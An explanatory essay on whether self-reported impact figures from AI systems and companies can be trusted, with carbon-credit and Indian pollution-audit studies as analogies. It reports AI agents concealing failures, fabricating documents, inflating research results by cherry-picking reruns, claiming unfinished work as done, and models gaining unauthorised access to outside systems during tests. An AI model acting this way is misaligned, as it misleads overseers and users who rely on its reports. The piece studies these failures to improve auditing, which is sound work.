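On average, the 11 models failed to mention a broken file reader in 62.5 percent of tasks. When the document didn't exist, they invented one and saved it as a file in 45 percent of cases. GPT-5 never did this, although it mentioned the broken reader no more often than the average model. The researchers set up these failures, so the rates don't show how often agents mislead users in ordinary work.

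The format of a report also affects whether a system discloses its failures. Guo and colleagues tested three models with and without strict rules for presenting the answer, such as multiple choice. On average, the models left 57.5 percent of failures unreported without the rules and 90 percent with them. An impact report with a box for "lives saved" and no way to enter "unknown" imposes the same kind of rule. Explicit instructions to be honest about failures cut concealment by the same three models from about 75 percent to 35 percent.

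More recent models have the same problem with harder work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a better way to train AI models. Both models reported inflated results. Sol actually achieved 15 percent of the gain that human researchers had achieved with a method neither model had seen, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

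Fable 5 and Sol repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Suppose a useless method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting only that run makes the method look like an improvement. Fable 5's transcript describes its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns entirely.

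### From refunds to prevented deaths

All of these experiments tested claims about completed tasks, and extending their results to claims about impact takes a further argument. A database can show whether an agent issued a refund, but a hospital's records can't show whether a treatment prevented a death, because they show a living patient whether the treatment saved him or he would have recovered anyway. If agents overstate their work even when a database could contradict them, they are likely to overstate their impact too, since no record could contradict those claims.

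People are also less likely to complain when a system overstates its impact than when it falsely reports that it completed a task. A customer whose refund never arrives will eventually call the airline, but a patient who would have recovered anyway may thank the hospital.

There are two good objections to this argument. First, agents may claim false successes because their training pushes them to finish tasks, and an agent that only has to estimate its impact might not be under the same pressure. Second, many tallies don't come from the system itself. Analysts, not the driving software, calculate the figures in Waymo's safety reports from crash records. So the argument applies most directly to a language model that writes its own impact report. Companies also have an interest in reporting a high number, but these experiments don't measure how often they inflate one.

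### How long the work would have taken

Estimates of time saved by AI are closer to impact claims, because they depend on the counterfactual time the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers can test such estimates with a randomised trial.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), the developers thought AI was speeding them up, but it made them slower. Their tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

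These developers knew their projects well, had no product to sell, and could track their time as they worked, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. They couldn't observe the same task done without AI, and more experience with the tool would not have changed that.

The result no longer describes current tools. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18 percent for developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase) and by 4 percent for new recruits (from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, possibly by much more than these estimates.

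In the follow-up, many developers refused to work without AI, even for a study, so those who depended on it most dropped out or withheld the tasks on which it helped most. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, in a statement quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. As the tools improve, fewer people are willing to work without them to provide a baseline.

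Self-reports have become very optimistic. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The estimated 18 percent cut in task time means working only 1.2 times as fast, and the top of its confidence interval, a 38 percent cut, means 1.6 times as fast. The survey is more recent and covers different people, so some of the gap may be real progress.

Looking back at March 2025, survey respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI. Around that time, METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down. The trial covered only one kind of developer and measured speed rather than value, but a tool that slows someone down has to improve the work a good deal to raise its value by 30 percent. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier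 trial in mind.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has Claude estimate the missing time. For Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that its help made them about 80 percent faster. The usual measure is

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ estimated time with AI.

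If an 80 percent gain means that a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes, the speedup is fivefold and the user saves 72 minutes. But if the task would have taken only 45 minutes without the AI, the speedup is 2.5-fold and the user saves 27 minutes. In this case, doubling the baseline makes the estimated saving nearly three times too high. And if the user would not have done the task without the AI, it saved no time, even if the result was useful.

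The weak point of the ratio is the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The time with AI is easier to establish, but METR (2026), which used the same ratio to analyse its staff's coding sessions, found that when one AI agent starts another, its messages can look as if a person typed them. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't know how skilled a user is or how they normally work. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on software tasks and found "promising accuracy" compared with people's estimates and with recorded times. The recorded times are the better test, because METR's trial showed that people's estimates can be wrong in the same direction. Neither comparison covers the many conversations about law, teaching or cooking.

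An estimate of a system's benefits also has to exclude failed tasks. According to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, then cut this to about 1.0 after allowing for how often Claude fails at tasks. If that is right, this adjustment removed almost half of the claimed benefit.

### Counting benefits more often than harms

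A tally can be badly wrong even if every entry in it is true. Suppose a system produces 100 benefits and 100 harms of equal size, so its net effect is zero. If it records 90 percent of the benefits and 30 percent of the harms, its tally will show 90 benefits and 30 harms, for a net gain of 60.

In general,

reported net effect = (b × B) − (h × H),

where B and H are the true numbers of benefits and harms, and b and h are the shares of each that the system records. With b at 0.9 and h at 0.3, the tally shows a gain as long as the harms are fewer than three times the benefits. If the system caused 250 harms and 100 benefits, it would list 75 harms and 90 benefits. It would report a gain of 15 when the true result was a loss of 150.

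More data doesn't help. If the system did ten times as much work, the first tally would show a gain of 600 instead of 60, with a narrower confidence interval around the wrong number. Anyone who knew the two recording rates could correct the result by dividing 90 by 0.9 and 30 by 0.3. But learning what share of the harms a system records requires finding some that it missed.

Even when nobody hides anything, a system's own records can capture its benefits more completely than its harms. For example, a hospital's AI agent logs each warning it sends, so the log lists every patient it might be credited with saving. If the agent fails to send a warning and the patient collapses at home a week later, the log contains nothing about the collapse.

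Even when an agent really does complete a task, it may have done something that should count against it. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that in 27 to 78 percent of successful runs on a similar benchmark, the agent had broken a procedure, for example by skipping a required check. A list of completed refunds would include all of these runs without showing the skipped checks.

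### A count that grew with the search

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. It began two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports the result, and Anthropic later described what further searches found.

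| Stage | Records searched | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 23 | No dedicated search | 0 |
| July 30 | 141,006 test runs | 3 |
| August | A set of transcripts that the first search missed | 4 |
| After that | About 481 million transcripts | 4 |

All four incidents had happened at a time when none were known. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate. These transcripts moved the date of the earliest known incident from April back to January.

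The count also depends on what qualifies. The first three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs affected the same organisation, and the fourth incident brought the number of runs to seven. Anthropic's total leaves out another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. So in September, an honest count could have been four incidents, five incidents or seven runs.

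The last search was much wider than the others. Software picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A search that missed half of such incidents would find all four known ones only 6 percent of the time, so a miss rate well above one half is unlikely. One that missed a quarter would find all four 32 percent of the time, so four cases are too few to rule out that miss rate. Anthropic also already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

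Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the count as it grew. A company that stopped after the first search could have kept reporting three incidents in good faith, and one that never searched could have reported none.

### Error, overclaiming and deception

An inflated number can result from honest error, overclaiming or deception. In an honest error, the reporter has some basis for the claim but is wrong. Overclaiming means going further than the evidence supports, for instance by presenting a guess as a measurement. In deception, the reporter has evidence that the claim is false or misleading but makes it anyway to get someone else to believe it.

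If the hospital agent that reported 300 lives saved took its baseline from old records without realising that those patients were sicker, it made an honest error. If it had no data on untreated patients and assumed that half would die, it overclaimed. If it found a trial that put the figure at 150 and left the trial out of its report, it deceived the hospital. The one-line report would be identical in all three cases.

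Transcripts sometimes help to tell the causes apart, but they can also mislead. In one run, a browser agent logged in to a website and correctly took the "Logout" link as proof that it had succeeded. It then clicked the link, which returned it to the start, and cited the "Login" link there as proof of success. Confusion explains this claim better than dishonesty does, although it looks like a lie from the outside.

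Guo and colleagues call the behaviour they measured deception, but their formula requires only that the report look better than the record. By the definitions above, some of their cases would be errors or overclaiming. They do note that agents often recognised an obstacle before inventing a substitute, which makes honest error unlikely in those cases. Owen and Bye had transcripts in which the models acknowledged that the reruns would inflate their scores, but still could not tell how far this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. The faults in the write-ups were mostly omissions, with few direct falsehoods.

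A system's own account doesn't settle what its impact was. Anthropic's July report explained its models' conduct largely by what the models had said they believed at the time. After more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased and that it should not have made such strong claims based on their statements.

The count of lives saved is too high whether the cause is honest error or deception, but the cause matters to anyone trying to predict the next count. Honest errors can go in either direction, so they may partly cancel out over many reports, although they can also lean one way, as the developers' errors did in METR's trial. A deceptive system's accuracy depends on whether it expects someone to check, so its record on claims that people did check, such as refunds, would be a poor guide to its honesty about prevented deaths.

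### When the tally becomes the reward

Training often rewards AI systems for appearing to do good work. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal explains that the people who graded models' answers during training preferred longer ones, which looked more thorough, so the models learned to write at length. Nolan also relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check. Claude Code supplied a full report and said it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, but OpenAI has acknowledged similar behaviour in its coding agent Codex, which sometimes claimed to have completed impossible tasks.

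Rewarding an agent for its impact tally can train it to claim rescues instead of preventing deaths, even though the tally seems to measure exactly what the operator wants. Suppose the hospital's agent can spend each hour either treating patients or searching the records for rescues to claim. An hour of treatment prevents one death and adds 1 to the tally. An hour of searching prevents no deaths but adds 3, because it turns up three patients who would have lived anyway but whom the agent can plausibly claim to have saved. Training that rewards the tally will therefore favour searching over treatment.

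Subtracting harms from a system's reward doesn't solve the problem, because the system can then raise its reward by recording fewer of them. The system with 100 benefits and 100 harms reported a gain of 60 because it recorded 90 of the benefits but only 30 of the harms. If it recorded only 10 harms, its reported gain would rise to 80 without anyone being better off. Weighting harms more heavily, as a cautious hospital might, makes this worse. If each recorded harm counts five times, recording 10 harms instead of 30 raises the total from 90 − 150 = −60 to 90 − 50 = +40, even though the system's actual effects are the same.

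The agent could also create dangers in order to avert them. For example, it could repeatedly open a door, putting a vase at risk, and claim to have saved the vase each time it closed the door.

All of this can happen even if the system doesn't understand its reward. If a company tests ten equally good versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest tally, it selects the version that was luckiest or counted its own impact most generously, just as Fable 5 kept the best of its reruns. The same happens when a hospital buys from whichever vendor reports the most lives saved, or when a manager's bonus depends on the figure.

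### What the operator knows and others don't

Ignoring self-reports would be a mistake, because the people and software that run a system often have the only record of what it did. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations affected by its first three incidents. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. An outsider who relied on complaints from victims would have counted no incidents at either. For Project Maven, the lack of such a record makes it impossible to say whether the software contributed to a particular death.

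Self-reports are also more believable when they are embarrassing. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by announcing a fourth incident, so readers can be fairly sure there were at least four. A company's count of its own harms is therefore best read as a minimum, but its count of benefits may be too high, because including doubtful cases makes the company look better.

Outsiders have also confirmed some favourable self-reports. The insurance institute's estimate of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was within a percentage point of Waymo's own. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, after seeing a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

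The value of such agreement depends on what the outsider saw. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it could find gaps in the reasoning but not incidents that the report left out. The evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to accept them largely on trust.

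## Whether outside verifiers catch inflated claims

Outside verifiers can approve inflated claims. An independent auditor has to approve the claim behind a carbon credit before it can be sold. Yet Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, estimated that about five in six of the 972 million credits they examined did not represent real reductions in emissions.

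A carbon credit is a claim that a project removed one tonne of carbon dioxide from the air or kept one tonne out. A credit for keeping carbon dioxide out closely resembles a "prevented" entry in an impact tally, because it depends on how much would have reached the air without the project.

### How a forest project earns credits

Many credits come from projects that protect tropical forests under a scheme known as REDD+. Leaving aside deductions, such as those for clearing that moves elsewhere, the calculation is

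credits = (baseline deforestation − observed deforestation) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare.

Satellites can measure deforestation, but the baseline is a forecast, which the developer made in the first generation of projects. The developer picked a "reference area" that supposedly faced similar threats, measured how fast forest had disappeared there, and used a model to project future loss. Developers could choose among several approved methods, according to *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One method did not specify how similar the threats to the reference area and the project area had to be.

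According to Drilled, a climate news outlet, the developer also hired the auditor, from a list approved by the registry that issues the credits, and then sold the credits. Each credit represents a tonne, so a higher baseline gave the developer more credits to sell. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that developers, auditors, registries and buyers all benefit when there are more credits.

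Suppose a developer forecasts that 100 hectares a year will disappear without the project, and only 20 do. At 250 tonnes per hectare, the project earns 20,000 credits for the 80 hectares it claims to have saved. If only 30 hectares would have disappeared anyway, the project saved 10 hectares and should have earned 2,500 credits. An auditor could measure the 20 lost hectares perfectly and still approve eight times as many credits as the project should have earned.

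Auditors also review the baseline, but this takes a lot of judgement. Giles counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reports that the rules of Verra, the largest registry, also gave developers flexibility in setting baselines. So an honest auditor could approve an inflated baseline because it followed the rules.

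### What researchers found when they recalculated

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, replaced the developers' forecasts with "synthetic controls". For each project, they combined unprotected areas that together had lost forest at about the same rate as the project area before the project began. They used later losses in those areas to estimate what would have happened without the project. Unlike a forecast, this method can account for later changes in the economy or government policy that affect both the project area and the comparison areas.

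The published study covered 26 sites in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Developers had expected up to 89 million credits from the projects with enough data. Only 5.4 million of these (6 percent) represented real reductions, according to the University of Cambridge's *Millions of carbon credits are generated by overestimating forest preservation*.

Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The share of credits that represented real reductions was 68 percent for projects that destroy the industrial gas HFC-23, 25 percent for avoided deforestation and 11 percent for efficient cookstoves. The researchers counted the share as zero for Chinese wind farms and American forest management because the underlying studies had found no statistically significant reduction. This may be too harsh, since a study can fail to detect a real reduction.

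*Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to assess 52 forest projects in 12 countries. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, reports that about 35 million of up to 228 million credits were probably real across the 48 projects with public credit data.

Swinfield and colleagues pooled six sets of estimates for 44 forest projects that auditors had approved, and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported (confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). But 36 of the 44 had reduced deforestation somewhat, and three had claimed less than they achieved. The average project claimed about four times too much. The overall figure is higher because some of the projects that issued the most credits exaggerated the most.

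| Estimate | Projects | Share of claimed reductions that were real |
|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 forest projects | 6% |
| Probst and colleagues | 2,346 projects of several kinds | about 16% |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 forest projects | about 15% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 forest projects | about 9% |

These estimates are not independent, because they cover some of the same projects and Swinfield and colleagues reuse results from West and Tang. They also disagree about individual forests. Probst and colleagues compared two research groups' results for the same 26 projects. One group estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits were real and the other 18.5 percent, and the correlation between their project-level results was only 0.4. Both groups found that most of the credits were not real, but neither could tell a particular developer with much confidence how many of its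 credits were real.

Swinfield and colleagues examined 17 projects to find out why the developers' baselines were too high. One project in Peru was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, their measure of remoteness, while its reference area was 13.8 hours away. People tend to clear accessible forest faster. Across the 17 projects, the choice of reference area explained about 57 percent of the excess and the forecasting models about 78 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because differences in how the developers and the researchers read satellite images partly offset them. The split is very uncertain because there were so few projects.

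### The certifiers' objections

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the retraction or heavy revision of West's study. One of them sits on a Verra advisory group. Their first objection is that the satellite data miss some clearing and report some that never happened. If both areas have the same error rates, then

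measured difference = true difference × (D − F),

where D is the share of real clearing that the data detect and F is the share of intact forest that they wrongly mark as cleared. In wet tropical forest, D is 0.83 and F is 0.002, so the data understate a project's effect by 17 percent. In drier parts of Africa, the figures are 0.19 and 0.08. A project there that stopped all clearing would seem to have stopped only 11 percent of it.

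They also object to the comparison areas. For one rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four areas were mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the comparison areas was in one. Finally, they found calculation errors. Correcting these would raise the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent, which hardly changes the conclusion.

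The objection about satellite data could matter much more, and Swinfield and colleagues tested it. In project areas, a public dataset recorded a median forest loss of 0.26 percent a year, while the developers' own data recorded 0.17 percent, so the public data weren't missing clearing that developers had found. West and colleagues used a different public dataset, so the objection could still apply to their figures. But three of the six pooled analyses used the dataset that Swinfield and colleagues tested, and they also found that too many credits had been issued.

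Verifiers have argued that independent studies overlook local threats, such as disputes over land. If projects tend to protect the most threatened forests, overlooking those threats would make the projects look less effective than they were. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong an overlooked factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The claims they had, for 23 projects, totalled 3.9 times their own estimate.

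| Strength of the overlooked factor | Projects whose claims it could justify |
|---|---|
| No overlooked factor | 5 of 23 |
| As strong as travel time, the strongest measured factor | 10 of 23 |
| Twice as strong | 15 of 23 |
| Three times as strong | 17 of 23 |

Nobody has identified a factor twice as strong as travel time. A developer could still be right that researchers misjudged one forest, but such errors are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

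Giles and Coglianese (2025) began the dispute about the auditors themselves with *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*. They examined 95 Verra projects that earlier studies had found to overstate their benefits. All 95 had passed an audit. Drilled reports that 21 of Verra's 33 approved auditors had worked on these projects, so the problem extended beyond a few careless firms.

In *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra replies that the researchers picked the 95 from 2,485 registered projects because they knew those 95 had overstated credits. Verra is right that such a sample can't show how often audits fail. Swinfield's sample is better for that purpose, because it covers 45 percent of the forest projects producing credits by 2020 and its selection depended on which projects had data. Swinfield's team could calculate a confidence interval for 42 projects, and 32 of those had claimed significantly too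 much.

### Taking the baseline away from the developer

Newer rules, including Verra's VM0048 method and the separate ART TREES standard, base the forecast on average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years, so developers can no longer pick a convenient reference area. Data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis.

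Swinfield and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement but not enough, because the baseline is still a forecast. In jurisdictions without a programme, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100 percent. If governments join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, the errors will inflate the reductions they are credited with. VM0048 also lets individual projects use the kind of spatial modelling that caused problems before.

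West and colleagues prefer to calculate the baseline afterwards, from what happened in similar unprotected forests. Some methods for tree planting and forest management already work this way. They warn that someone could manipulate this baseline too, by deliberately damaging the comparison forests to make the project look better.

None of these studies isolates the effect of letting developers hire their own auditors. To measure that, researchers would have to change how some auditors get their work and compare them with auditors whose arrangements stayed the same.

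### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions.

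The audit system required auditors to recertify every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could revoke their licences for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

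The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
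- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants audited under the old arrangement. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings put the figure at 59 percent. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

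Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in 20. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them, so better auditors can't explain the whole improvement.

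The plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement. A few very dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

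Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because higher pay without repeat readings would let auditors pocket the money, and repeat readings alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that might rehire them. Reported pollution under the new arrangement jumped when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus. But auditors had become less accurate or plants cleaner during the first year, so this estimate depends on assumptions about the trend. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

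### What carries over to autonomous systems

| | Usual Gujarat audit | New Gujarat audit | First-generation forest credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the verifier | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer, from an approved list |
| Who paid the verifier | The plant | A central pool | The developer |
| What the verifier compared the result with | A legal limit | A legal limit | The developer's forecast |
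| What someone else could measure again | Pollution | Pollution | Forest loss, but not the forecast |

A company that hires a verifier for its impact tally creates the same conflict of interest as a Gujarat plant that hires its own auditor. Neither the board that reviewed the 54 terrorist plots nor the insurance institute that studied Waymo depended for work on the organisation it was checking.

The Gujarat method should work well for checking counts. If a hospital's AI agent reports that 800 of its 1,000 patients survived and one verifier checks that claim, a second verifier can recheck a random 200 patients against hospital and death records. The hospital can then pay the first verifier according to how many of those 200 cases it got right.

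Gujarat could reward auditors for accuracy because the colleges had measured the same pollution. That method fails for the agent's claim that it saved 300 lives, because nobody can measure how many patients would have died without the agent. If the agent estimated this baseline from old records of sicker patients, a second verifier who uses those records will repeat the error. Paying verifiers to agree with each other would encourage them to share assumptions, including wrong ones.

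A verifier can still test the method used to set a baseline by applying it where the system is absent, as researchers did when they compared deforestation forecasts with later losses in places without a programme. For driverless cars, an analyst could predict next year's crashes in a city that has only human drivers and compare the prediction with police records. A large error would be a good reason to distrust the method. A small error would be encouraging but would not prove that the method works in cities where driverless cars already operate.

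Buyers of AI systems may also want accurate impact claims more than buyers of carbon credits do. A company can advertise that it has offset its emissions even if the forest was never in danger, but a hospital that buys ineffective software will see no improvement in its patients. The hospital's interest in accuracy is strongest before the purchase, because once it has announced hundreds of lives saved, it has a reason to prefer a lenient verifier.

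Gujarat's regulator could also act on what auditors found. In over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors measured pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off. An accurate audit of an AI company's tally would give the company much less reason to make its system safer if no customer or regulator acted on the result.

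## How an independent audit of an impact tally would work

To audit the hospital agent's report of 300 lives saved among 1,000 patients, an auditor would have to check that 800 patients survived, then re-estimate how many would have lived without the agent. The audit has seven steps.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the baseline | A written plan, finished before anyone looks at the outcomes | Picking the most flattering comparison afterwards |
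| Check the event log | Death, pharmacy and insurance records from outside the agent's own system | Missing deaths, and treatments that never happened |
| Obtain the exposure | A full list of the patients whom the agent began to treat | Difficult cases left out |
| Re-estimate under several baselines | Records of similar patients who had other treatment or none | A result that depends on one convenient baseline |
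| Review a sample of cases blind | Case files without the outcome or the name of whoever chose the treatment | Hindsight, and harms that nobody logged |
| Look for credit claimed twice | The tallies of other organisations involved | The same life in several reports |
| Publish a range | The results of the other six steps | False precision |

### The hospital report, audited

"300 lives saved" doesn't specify a period, a group of patients or an alternative. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what a company is claiming about its AI system, what it tested, and whether the two match. After those questions, the hospital's claim might read: "Of the patients whom the agent began treating last year, 300 more were alive a year later than if nobody had treated them." The auditor would add treatment by the hospital's own doctors as a second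 baseline, because the hospital is choosing between them and the agent. The hospital can no longer commit to a baseline before the year begins, but the auditor can still give the audit plan to a third party before opening the outcome data.

The auditor next checks the log for missing deaths. Suppose the log contains 200 deaths. The patients' insurers know of 165, and 150 of those are in the log, so the log includes about 91 percent of the deaths known to the insurers. If it includes the same share of all deaths, the true number is 200 ÷ 0.91, or about 220. That total includes 15 deaths that only the insurers recorded and about 5 that neither source did. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method assumes that deaths missing from one source are no more likely than other deaths to be missing from the second. Patients who moved abroad and died there may be missing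 from both, in which case 220 is too low. Pharmacy records would also reveal false successes, such as drugs that the agent logged as given but nobody gave.

Admissions records might then show that the agent began treating 1,100 patients, not 1,000. It handed 100 of them to doctors when they got worse, and their files in its log ended there. Only 40 of those 100 lived. In total, 780 + 40 = 820 of the 1,100 patients survived, a rate of 74.5 percent instead of 80 percent.

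With the corrected counts, the auditor can compare the 820 survivors with several baselines. The intervals below account only for random variation and assume that each baseline rate comes from 1,100 comparison patients.

| Baseline | Expected survivors | Difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment, from old records (50 percent survive) | 550 | 270 more | 227 to 313 more |
| No treatment, adjusted for how ill this year's patients were (65 percent) | 715 | 105 more | 63 to 147 more |
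| The hospital's doctors (75 percent) | 825 | 5 fewer | 45 fewer to 35 more |

The auditor should reject the first row, because the patients in the old records were sicker. In the other two rows, treatment by the agent was much better than no treatment, but there is no sign that the agent did better than the doctors.

Even if the agent caused 5 more deaths than it prevented, both numbers could be large. Judging from the survival rates alone, it could have caused anywhere from 5 to 280 deaths that the doctors would have avoided. Reviewing cases can narrow this range. Suppose experienced doctors read 200 randomly chosen files, each cut off at the moment of decision, without knowing who chose the treatment or what happened next. If they would have ordered the same treatment at the same time in 170 of them, the agent's choice can have changed the outcome for only about 15 percent of patients,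 or 165 of the 1,100. If deaths caused and prevented add up to at most 165 and differ by 5, the agent caused at most 85 deaths and prevented at most 80.

These limits have their own sampling error, and they assume that the reviewers would make the same decisions as the doctors on duty. Reviewers with time to think may be more careful, so each file should go to two of them, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed. Reviewers should not see the outcome, because a treatment tends to look like a mistake to anyone who knows the patient died. The sample must also include patients for whom the agent did nothing, since a missed warning leaves no action to review.

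To find credit claimed twice, the auditor would ask the ward and the drug's manufacturer which patients their own figures of 300 cover and which baseline they used. If all three organisations compared the same patients with no treatment, they have counted the same lives and share credit for the corrected figure of 105. Comparing the agent with the doctors isolates the agent's contribution, because the doctors would have had the same nurses and drugs. A single tally can also count a life twice if the agent treats a patient in March and again in June and logs two rescues.

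The published result would give both valid rows of the table, the limits on deaths caused and prevented, and a list of what the auditor couldn't check. It should keep the rows separate, because if they were merged into one range, from 45 fewer survivors to 147 more, nobody could tell which comparison a number in that range referred to. It should also name the agent's version, since a software update could make the result out of date.

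### How much AI developers let outsiders check

Few AI developers publish enough for an outsider to start on these steps. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable from the information released alongside them.

The sample is small, and a claim that outsiders can't verify may still be true. The reasons for failure are more useful than the percentage. Most often the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to what they would need to repeat it. Only the last involves anything a company might want to keep secret, and clearer wording would take almost no effort.

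For AI agents, even basic safety documents are often missing. Staufer, Feng and colleagues looked for public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Of 240 entries on safety and evaluation, 135 were empty. Only four agents had safety documents that covered the agent itself rather than the model underneath, and only three had documented testing by outsiders. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some companies may have done tests they didn't publish.

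The index also records details that affect whether an auditor could check an event log. Ten agents show users detailed traces of their actions, but for many of the agents sold to businesses it is unclear whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Matching an agent's log against other organisations' records may be even harder, because only seven agents publish stable technical identifiers that let websites recognise them, and six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. If an agent's log lists 1,000 cancellations of fraudulent orders, a shop may be unable to tell from its own records which cancellations the agent made. ChatGPT Agent is the exception, because it signs each request with a cryptographic signature that websites can check.

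The published part of a company's report can also give a better impression than the whole. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would act against their instructions or their developer's intentions. Examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. That reason matters because the next model will be more capable. In the hospital's case, the withheld material might be the 100 patients whom the agent handed over.

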